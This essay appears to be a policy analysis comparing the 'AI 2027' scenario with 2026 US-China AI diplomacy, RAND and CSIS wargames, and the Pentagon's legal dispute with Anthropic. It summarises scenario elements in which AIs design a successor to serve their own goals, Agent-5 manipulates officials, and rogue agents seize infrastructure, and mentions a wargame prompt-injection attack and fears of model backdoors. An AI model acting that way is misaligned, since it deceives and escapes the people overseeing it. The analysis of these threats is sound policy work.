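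### A treaty that enforces itself

The race ending addresses cheating ingeniously by having each country replace its existing AIs with the jointly designed Consensus-1 in 2029, step by step, under international monitoring.

This arrangement is meant to work without trust. Suppose two countries that started out equally strong have each replaced 30 percent of their systems when one of them breaks the agreement. The new systems are loyal to the treaty, so the violator has to fight 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's, with 0.7 units of strength against 1.3. Once the replacement is nearly complete, each country's own AIs will search for any secret datacenter its government has kept.

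It works less well between unequal countries. In August 2027 American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI computing and China has 10 percent. If those figures still held in 2029 and strength were proportional to computing, the United States could cheat after replacing 30 percent of its systems and still have 49 units against 31. It would keep the advantage until it had replaced about 43 percent. China would therefore want the Americans to replace nearly half of their systems before it replaced any, and it would be hard to persuade Washington to agree.

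The scheme also works only if people can build an AI that reliably obeys a treaty. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say this is impossible today and will become easy only after researchers learn to control superintelligence. In the race ending, researchers haven't learned to do so, and the two AIs design Consensus-1 to serve themselves. Foreign inspectors can confirm that the Americans have replaced their chips, but not what goals the new system has. Cold War inspectors could measure a missile without relying on the weapon they were inspecting.

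### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China have begun AI diplomacy earlier than they do in *AI 2027*. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that in September the two governments' negotiators discussed AI alongside trade.

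A few days later, Xi visited Washington and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government's statement still calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

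The next round was due by November, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By late October, officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he wanted the two sides to have a way to notify each other of risks and to exchange ideas on how to test large models, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *Bessent: US to consult China on "super intelligence" during Shenzhen APEC meeting* (2026).

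When the leaders met on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for keeping AI under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterward they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This promise is broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

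The promise would be directly relevant to the race ending, in which American commanders take humans out of the loop in 2028. But it would be very hard to check, because a foreign government can't see whether an officer approved an attack, or whether the officer did more than accept an AI's advice. The United States would have kept its promise even if Agent-5 had persuaded a general to approve an attack.

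The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline and the 1971 accident agreement, and its value will depend on whether anyone uses it. With such a channel, the President in *AI 2027* could warn Beijing about Agent-4, but the warning would also reveal to Beijing that the American program was in trouble. China might also not respond. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

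Neither government has agreed to slow its AI development. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said that competition wouldn't affect the promise about military decisions, and that American companies needed to keep their lead. After the September summit, ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quoted analysts who likewise saw a shared danger but expected more rivalry between the two countries.

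These talks suggest that *AI 2027* is too pessimistic in having diplomacy fail completely, at least for the period before either side thinks it is about to win. They don't show that the President would have accepted a pause in November 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The dialogue they have set up is only between their two governments, so it excludes the countries that supply the chips and host the bases. CNAS recommends that Washington open separate channels on AI with its allies and put AGI on the agenda.

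## What do officials do when they play out an AI crisis?

Exercises like Canada's are the closest evidence of what officials would do in an AI crisis, because no president has yet had to choose between a lead in AI and a treaty, or respond to an attack by an AI that nobody controls. RAND has run hundreds of these exercises, and its players often behaved differently from the officials in *AI 2027*.

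### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

RAND used the "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to AI. In the first half of 1995 it also ran six games about information warfare during a conflict between Iran and the United States, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AGI games, in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. They discuss what the crisis means, consider options that their fictional staff have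 prepared, and recommend a response. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they do it again. Notetakers record what the players wanted to know, which capabilities they lacked, and which plans they wished someone had already written.

By October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 people per run. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations, but RAND has published results for only some of them.

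| Scenario | The crisis | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China starts a crash program to build AGI, and an American company says it already has it | 6 |
| Cyber Surprise | A rival gains a sudden advantage in cyberwarfare | 6 |
| Robot Insurgency | An unknown attacker takes over machines and infrastructure | 4 |
| Viral Uplift | A virus made with AI escapes and causes a pandemic | 10 |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | AI disrupts the economy and society | 26 in total |

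### An attack with no known attacker

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a huge cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

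All four groups tried to work out who was behind the attack, because their response depended on the answer. If it was China, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They couldn't mobilize against China and ask it for close cooperation in the same week, so they also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating datacenters that might be infected.

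The think tank CSIS ran wargames on destructive cyberattacks for *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (text reproduced by The Republic of Agora, 2025). Players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind an attack. But in Robot Insurgency, players who feared further attacks leaned toward more aggressive action. Uncertainty can therefore delay a response or hasten it, depending on what players are unsure about. One CSIS player wanted to do both: "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action."

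Every group in Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down dangerous machines but doubted that the government could do it. Officials didn't know which machines were most at risk, and they would need help from the companies, some of them foreign, that made and ran the machines. Some players wanted physical off switches, since a hacked machine might not respond to a command sent over a network. Two groups also worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

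Once the players knew the attacker was an AI, all four groups wanted to strike back but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected datacenter to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group realized the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet links it would need to organize a response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy suspicious robots.

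All four groups wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI. They also wanted ways to deter governments, especially China's, from exploiting the chaos. Some players in every group wanted plans for quickly building AI to defend against AI attacks. That is a reasonable request, but officials would be relying on AI systems when they had most reason to distrust them. Leaders make a similar choice in the race ending of *AI 2027* when they hand more of their defenses to Agent-5.

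### The other side's moonshot

Two Moonshots is closer to the plot of *AI 2027*. American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for help.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that the players had to decide how far to believe China's timetable and the company's announcement, since both rested on technical claims that the government had no ready way to check. The players also argued about what China would gain by reaching AGI first and what was holding American companies back. They often favored public investment and looser energy rules, and they discussed giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

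Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. How long players thought they had to act depended on what each of them meant by AGI.

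This is good evidence for Mueller's argument that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can do. It also supports the idea in *AI 2027* that some experienced people will act as if a short lead were decisive, whether or not it would be, and will try to get around the procedures that might slow them down.

Cyber Surprise deals with something like the "wonder weapon" in Mitre's Senate testimony. In May 2026, RAND held a "cyber surprise" exercise during a retreat at Sunnylands, an estate in California. The guests included senior officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff from both parties and leaders from several AI companies. According to Sunnylands (2026), they shared a concern that existing systems might not keep up with AI's progress.

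### Pandemics, jobs and a national champion

RAND's other crises receive less attention in *AI 2027*, or none.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) had 119 people play out a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In the scenario, several governments and other groups were also racing to get similar weapons. The players debated whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. They most wanted better disease surveillance and early warning, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

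*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma 2026) covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of a job faster than the government could help them. They also considered how to get through a period in which the government might lose its legitimacy as well as control of the technology. AI companies are planning for a similar worst case, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi 2026). By contrast, the leaders in *AI 2027* care about public opinion, but popular anger never prevents them from making their own decisions.

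*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND's European branch ran in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the game, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, an AI model whose developer the government had publicly funded. Restraining the developer meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The officials also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on the developer's assessment. Then a competitor published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so the officials could no longer solve the problem through their influence over the first company.

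The European officials spent part of the game debating whether they faced a national crisis. They wanted governments to agree beforehand on what would count as one. *AI 2027* mostly skips this stage, when a government has alarming information but hasn't decided who should handle it.

### Would they have voted to stop Agent-4?

RAND's players asked for evidence more often than the officials in *AI 2027* do. They questioned China's timetable and wanted proof that the American company had built AGI. No one in the scenario's White House asks for evidence that DeepCent is two months behind.

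The players were about as divided as the scenario's Oversight Committee, and for much the same reason, since some feared China more and others feared the AI more. That makes the committee's 6–4 vote plausible. But RAND asks players to discuss and recommend, and its published findings don't show which side would have won a vote on Agent-4.

Players and fictional officials also wanted similar things from AI companies. The White House in *AI 2027* helps OpenBrain and relies on its expertise. The RAND players wanted to help companies grow, but also wanted reliable information from them and an agreed way of working together before a crisis began. In *AI 2027*, the government gets closer oversight only after a whistleblower goes to the press.

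The exercises differ most clearly from *AI 2027* in how governments treat other countries. Every Robot Insurgency group called for international cooperation, and the European officials debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries. In *AI 2027*, the White House gives its allies obsolete models and turns down China's offer of a pause.

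Comparing the players in Robot Insurgency with the President in *AI 2027* isn't a fair test of whether real officials are more sensible than the scenario writers think. In the second half of the game, the players learn from their briefing that a rogue AI is guilty. The President has only some worrying signs about Agent-4, while the company wants to keep using it and a Chinese rival is close behind. His position is more like the first half of the game, when the players considered mobilizing against China because it might have been responsible. Players can also agree in principle that allies matter without giving anything up. A real president would have to offer allies something, such as access to a model that he wanted to keep secret.

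### Games with an opponent

Nobody plays China in RAND's games. The designers write both stages of the crisis beforehand, so the second stage follows regardless of what the players recommended in the first. A group that sends warships toward Taiwan never finds out whether China would have backed down or fired on them. The games can therefore show what officials might try, but not whether a crisis would escalate.

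In July 2026, members of two House committees, from both parties, played the American government in a CSIS exercise about a crisis that began in the summer of 2027. An AI agent called Red Kraken played China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that its designers trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the private companies that run critical infrastructure, and whether moving American forces would deter China or make matters worse. Defense One (2026) reported that the attacks included stolen credentials, interference with logistics and a misinformation campaign. In the last one, the attackers tried to trick an AI system into following malicious instructions. The organizers sent reporters out of the room so the lawmakers could speak freely.

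An AI opponent can make many moves quickly, but it may not make the moves a Chinese leader would. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, worked on a 2024 study, led by Max Lamparth, that compared language models with human players. The researchers gave 214 national security experts a crisis between the United States and China, then asked the models to simulate the same teams. The models' overall choices resembled the experts' in many ways, but the two groups differed on particular actions. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference, and the simulated debates were unrealistically harmonious. Today's models are much more capable and may imitate people better, but nobody can check how closely Red Kraken resembles Xi Jinping's advisers.

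Schneider's larger study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), written with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, concerns nuclear escalation. In its wargame, 580 players worked in groups to lead a fictional nuclear-armed country through a crisis with another. The researchers gave some groups a cyber weapon that could get into the enemy's nuclear command system, and told some that their own system was vulnerable to one. They found no immediate push among the vulnerable groups to use their nuclear weapons before losing them, though many people would expect one. They were more worried about the groups with the cyber weapon, because those groups tended to trust it too much and to attack the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively. Some vulnerable groups also wanted to delegate or automate launch decisions, which would make an accidental war more likely.

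Fearon worries about a crisis in which each side expects the other to strike first, but Schneider's players were more dangerous when they felt confident than when they felt afraid. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a disarming strike would probably fail, but a president who believed an AI's prediction of success might still order one. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President chooses total victory partly because American cyberattacks are going well, as Schneider's groups might have done.

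### Games that AI-safety researchers run

Other games last longer and let the players compete directly. In Intelligence Rising, teams of players run governments and AI companies over several fictional years, deciding what to research, what to keep secret and when to cooperate. Facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years reported that racing usually made the situation less stable, and that games generally ended well only when rivals cooperated despite strong reasons to compete. Players often reached international agreements but found them harder to keep. Theft and sabotage through cyberattacks mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

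Those patterns resemble *AI 2027* in several ways, but the players negotiated agreements more readily than the scenario's leaders do. The players could walk across the room and talk, an advantage real governments lack. The patterns also come from what the facilitators noticed and remembered, not from a controlled comparison like Schneider's.

The AI Futures Project's exercises include a player who acts for the AI systems. This fills a gap in RAND's games, because a human playing the AI can lie, bargain and look for weaknesses in everyone else's plans. But the exercises aren't an independent test of the scenario, since Kokotajlo and his colleagues used them to write it. Whoever plays the AI also has to guess what a superintelligence would want, and people who have read a lot about AI takeover will probably make similar guesses.

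### What can a two-hour game show?

A player who recommends a blockade doesn't have to explain it to Congress or to the families of the dead. This could make players reckless, or more cooperative than real leaders because they lose nothing by trusting China in a game.

The designers also choose the kind of crisis. RAND's team built Robot Insurgency around the loss of control of AI because the potential harm was so large. The players couldn't discover that the culprit was an ordinary criminal gang, or that the first reports were wrong. The game therefore suggests what officials might do if they became convinced that an AI had gone rogue, but gives no evidence that this is likely to happen.

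The samples are small, too. Robot Insurgency had 50 players, but people in the same room influence each other, so it's safer to treat the sample as four groups. If each group had a 47 percent chance of asking for a back channel to China, all four would ask about 5 percent of the time, so their unanimity is just about compatible with half of all such groups not asking. Ten unanimous groups would be stronger evidence, since the same reasoning would put each group's chance at 74 percent or more. These calculations also assume that RAND picked its groups at random, but it invited people who already worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it.

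Only 17 of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency were current or former government principals or staff. The other 33 were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. One group of 12 had just one member with government experience. Another was made up entirely of current and former officials, so it is the best of the four groups for predicting how a real committee would behave, though it is a single group that played for one afternoon.

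These weaknesses matter less for RAND's goal, which Girven describes as "not prediction but preparedness". A game can uncover a missing capability even if the players would behave differently in real life. If a room of experienced people can't say who has the authority to turn off a city's driverless cars, that problem exists whether or not an AI ever hijacks one. In 2019 the American government ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise about a flu pandemic that began in China. It exposed confusion over which agencies were in charge and shortages of medical supplies. The government hadn't fixed either problem when COVID-19 arrived a few months later, so both returned.

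RAND's players repeatedly found that they lacked the tools they needed, whereas the officials in *AI 2027* mostly have them and must decide whether to use them. This is the most useful criticism of the scenario to come out of the games.

### Who pays for RAND's games?

RAND isn't a neutral outsider in the dispute between scenario writers and their critics. Smith and colleagues disclose that RAND's AGI work receives gifts made or recommended by donors including Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Founders Pledge. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, have been among the largest supporters of AI-safety research. Both have given money to MIRI, whose co-founder proposed enforcing an AI treaty with airstrikes. The collection by Kreps and colleagues, which includes Fearon's and Mueller's chapters, lists the same donors.

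RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, and the published work gives some reason to believe it. Fearon rejects one of the main military arguments for fearing a rival's AGI, and Mueller doubts that AGI will arrive before the 2030s. But even without dictating answers, donors can affect which questions researchers have the time and money to study. Donors who worried mainly about Taiwan's ports, for example, might have wanted games with more blockades and fewer rogue AIs.

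Because of this overlap, agreement between RAND and AI-safety researchers is also weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups. When both treat a rogue AI as something a president should plan for, they may have reached that view partly by reading the same papers and talking to the same people. The 26 games on economic disruption are a partial exception. Sytsma and his co-authors paid for that study from RAND's own resources, which include unrestricted gifts. The players worried most about job losses.

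## How have Congress, the courts and the Pentagon dealt with AI companies?

Players in an exercise sit in one room and recommend one response, but real decisions pass through departments, a legislature and sometimes a courtroom, and the people involved may never agree on their goals.

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, offered three ways of explaining such decisions in *Essence of Decision* (1971), his study of the Cuban missile crisis:

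- Rational actor: the government has goals, compares its options and picks the best one.
- Organizational routines: the government is a collection of large organizations, each doing what its procedures have prepared it to do.
- Bargaining: officials with different jobs and interests push for different things, and the outcome may be something that none of them wanted.

These explanations can lead to different conclusions. Soviet crews didn't camouflage the missile sites they were building in Cuba, though the plan depended on secrecy. An analyst who thinks of Moscow as a rational actor might suspect that Khrushchev wanted the Americans to see the sites. Allison thought it more likely that the crews had built them as they did at home, where they never used camouflage. On the American side, the CIA and the Air Force lost several days arguing over which should fly the spy plane that found the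 missiles.

### Washington in the scenario

*AI 2027* uses all three explanations, but not equally:

| Institution | What it does in the story | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Advisers disagree about nationalizing OpenBrain in February 2027, but by August the White House concentrates on beating China | Bargaining, then rational actor |
| Pentagon | Procurement rules slow its use of AI in late 2026, but later it draws up attack plans on request and adopts Agent-5 quickly | Routines, then rational actor |
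| Oversight Committee | Splits 6–4 over Agent-4 | Bargaining |
| Congress | Objects to the race and issues subpoenas | Rational actor with little power |
| Courts | Nothing, in the race ending | None |

AI 2027 portrays the government most realistically early in the story, and the government's divisions matter less as AI improves. By December 2027, Agent-5 is the most skillful bargainer in Washington, trading favors by telling one politician what another wants.

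Congress's weakness in the scenario is more realistic than it looks. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021. In the scenario, Congress has only about ten weeks after the subpoenas before it is probably too late. An executive at a private company would probably find it harder than McGahn did to resist for two years, but could easily delay for ten weeks.

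Leaving out the courts is harder to defend, because the government in *AI 2027* controls OpenBrain mainly through a contract. In February 2027 the White House adds security requirements to the company's Pentagon contract. By May the contract also requires staff to have security clearances, and in October the White House expands it to create the Oversight Committee. OpenBrain never refuses, and the nearest thing to resistance is an employee protest that persuades the White House not to replace the chief executive.

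### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In 2026 a disagreement over one clause in a Pentagon contract led to two lawsuits. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that by February 2026 the armed forces and intelligence agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon begins to expand its direct contracts with OpenBrain only in late 2026. The scenario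 was right that procurement is slow, but the Pentagon started earlier and got further than it does in the scenario.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own. He also thought surveillance law was out of date. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

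The Pentagon thought the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how to use what they buy. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Commanders would not want to wait for that permission. Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position in the case. He wrote that military operations become less certain if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

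On February 24, 2026, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to the country and essential to it.

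### What can the Defense Production Act do?

Hegseth never carried out this threat, so no court has decided whether he could have. The act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the President require companies to accept defense orders and fill them before other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. But the regulations allow a supplier to reject an order if the customer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that both exceptions applied to an order for Claude without restrictions.

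The White House in *AI 2027* plans the more drastic step of taking datacenters from OpenBrain's competitors and giving them to OpenBrain. The original Defense Production Act let the President requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The President would now have to rely on his power to allocate facilities. Five companies that stood to lose their main business would have good reason to ask a judge whether that power extends that far.

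### A weekend to leave

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

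Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The agency that runs a shared AI service for the government suspended Claude at once, and the State Department told its staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed within days. Anthropic had taken 18 months to get its clearance, but most of these agencies dropped it in less than a week. Adopting a new tool is slow because many offices have to approve it, but anyone who controls the network can block a website.

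But the government wasn't following a single plan. On March 2 Michael wrote a memo calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", and the next day Hegseth signed the formal designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

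Lin concluded that "two separate courses of action" were under way inside the government, which fits Allison's picture of officials bargaining with one another. A rational actor might also punish a supplier in public to get better terms in private. But this explanation is less plausible if the officials believed that Anthropic might sabotage their systems, because they would then not want its software even on better terms.

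The government's lawyers also emphasized Claude's refusal in 2025 of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial version, which has stricter safeguards than the government one, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice. Like the uncamouflaged missiles, the refusals resulted from a routine but could easily be mistaken for a deliberate choice.

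### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California suit challenged the February 27 orders and a designation under an older military procurement law. The Washington suit challenged a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo. After delivering a model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic. Lin held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public. She added that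 the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation, because it didn't want judges to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that the model's unpredictability was a legitimate concern even without the worry about a remote kill switch, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). His colleague Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

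On September 25 Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both rulings can stand because the two cases concern different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but the rest of the government doesn't have to exclude it.

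The majority's concern about unpredictability is reasonable, and AI-safety researchers share it. But every large model is unpredictable, so a secretary could use this argument alone to exclude any AI company. On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, saying the ruling gave the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, since that court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

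### Would OpenBrain have refused?

In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps the government informed because it thinks only the executive branch can still stop it. Anthropic had the same reason to cooperate and more to fear. It told the court that the full set of penalties could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, far more than its Pentagon agreement was worth, and more than a hundred business customers asked whether it was safe to keep working with the company. Anthropic still refused the terms the government wanted to add to its contract, which counts against the scenario's assumption that a leading company will accept any such terms.

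The dispute supports *AI 2027* in other ways. In October 2027 the White House worries that OpenBrain's aims may differ from the country's. Michael's memo expressed much the same fear, warning of "hidden biases or backdoors" in a model from a hostile company. The real Pentagon also insisted on a contract that didn't rule out fully autonomous weapons, two years before commanders in the scenario's race ending take humans out of the loop. This shows that the Pentagon resisted a written limit, not that it planned to build such a weapon with Claude.

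The outcome also depended on how easily the Pentagon could replace Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and one of them made a deal within hours. In the scenario, OpenBrain's American rivals start three to nine months behind it. If its models were that much better, the Pentagon couldn't easily drop the company. Each side would then need the other more, which might lead to the close partnership the scenario describes. It might also lead to a harsher struggle, because a government that can't switch suppliers has a stronger motive to take control of the one it has.

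### The government comes back

On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would give selected organizations access to Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company didn't want to release it more widely. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. On April 17 Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together. Around the same time, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cites. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was defending its ban on Anthropic in court at the time.

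The government's response to Mythos is the best evidence for the view in *AI 2027* that a powerful model draws a company and the government together. Officials reacted much as their counterparts in the scenario react to Agent-2's hacking ability, but ten months before the scenario's date. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described an administration that had been close to contemptuous of AI safety a year before and was now reconsidering. But cooperation on Mythos didn't end the lawsuits. Officials who wanted the model worked with Anthropic while government lawyers called the company untrustworthy, and nobody required them to agree on one policy.

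Anthropic's advantage also seemed likely to be brief. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that experts soon realized other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would before long. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for evaluating the most advanced models and giving the government early access to them. A voluntary system could miss any model a company kept for its own research, as could Britain's agreement with OpenBrain in the scenario.

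Trump's other directive that month reads like a response to the Anthropic dispute. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can, without approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also blames the Biden administration for making the armed forces dependent on single vendors. That policy runs counter to the scenario, in which the government builds its whole strategy around one company. A military that buys from several suppliers can replace any of them, and it would also find it harder to gather the country's computing power in one place.

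The government has shown some interest in owning part of the AI companies. Trump said his team would "look into" having them give the American public a stake, according to R&D World, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI firms, to be paid in stock. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested giving the government shares voluntarily, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In *AI 2027*, the President's advisers talk him out of nationalization by warning that it would kill the goose that lays the golden eggs. The scenario doesn't consider partial ownership, which would avoid that problem.

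### Bills without laws

Congress had passed none of its major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI by December 4, 2026. That week Transformer compared the three strongest in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
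| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm others |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

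The bills face several obstacles. Their sponsors disagree about whether companies should need permission in advance, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican supporter. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then the President's signature. Trump has chosen a voluntary system instead. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

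This record supports the way *AI 2027* treats legislation. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals call for immediate regulation in July 2027 and fail because OpenBrain already has the President's support. Even if Congress passed a law, it might come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so they would begin in June 2028 if Congress had passed the act the day *Transformer* wrote about it. By then, in the scenario's race ending, Agent-5 has spent months advising most senior officials.

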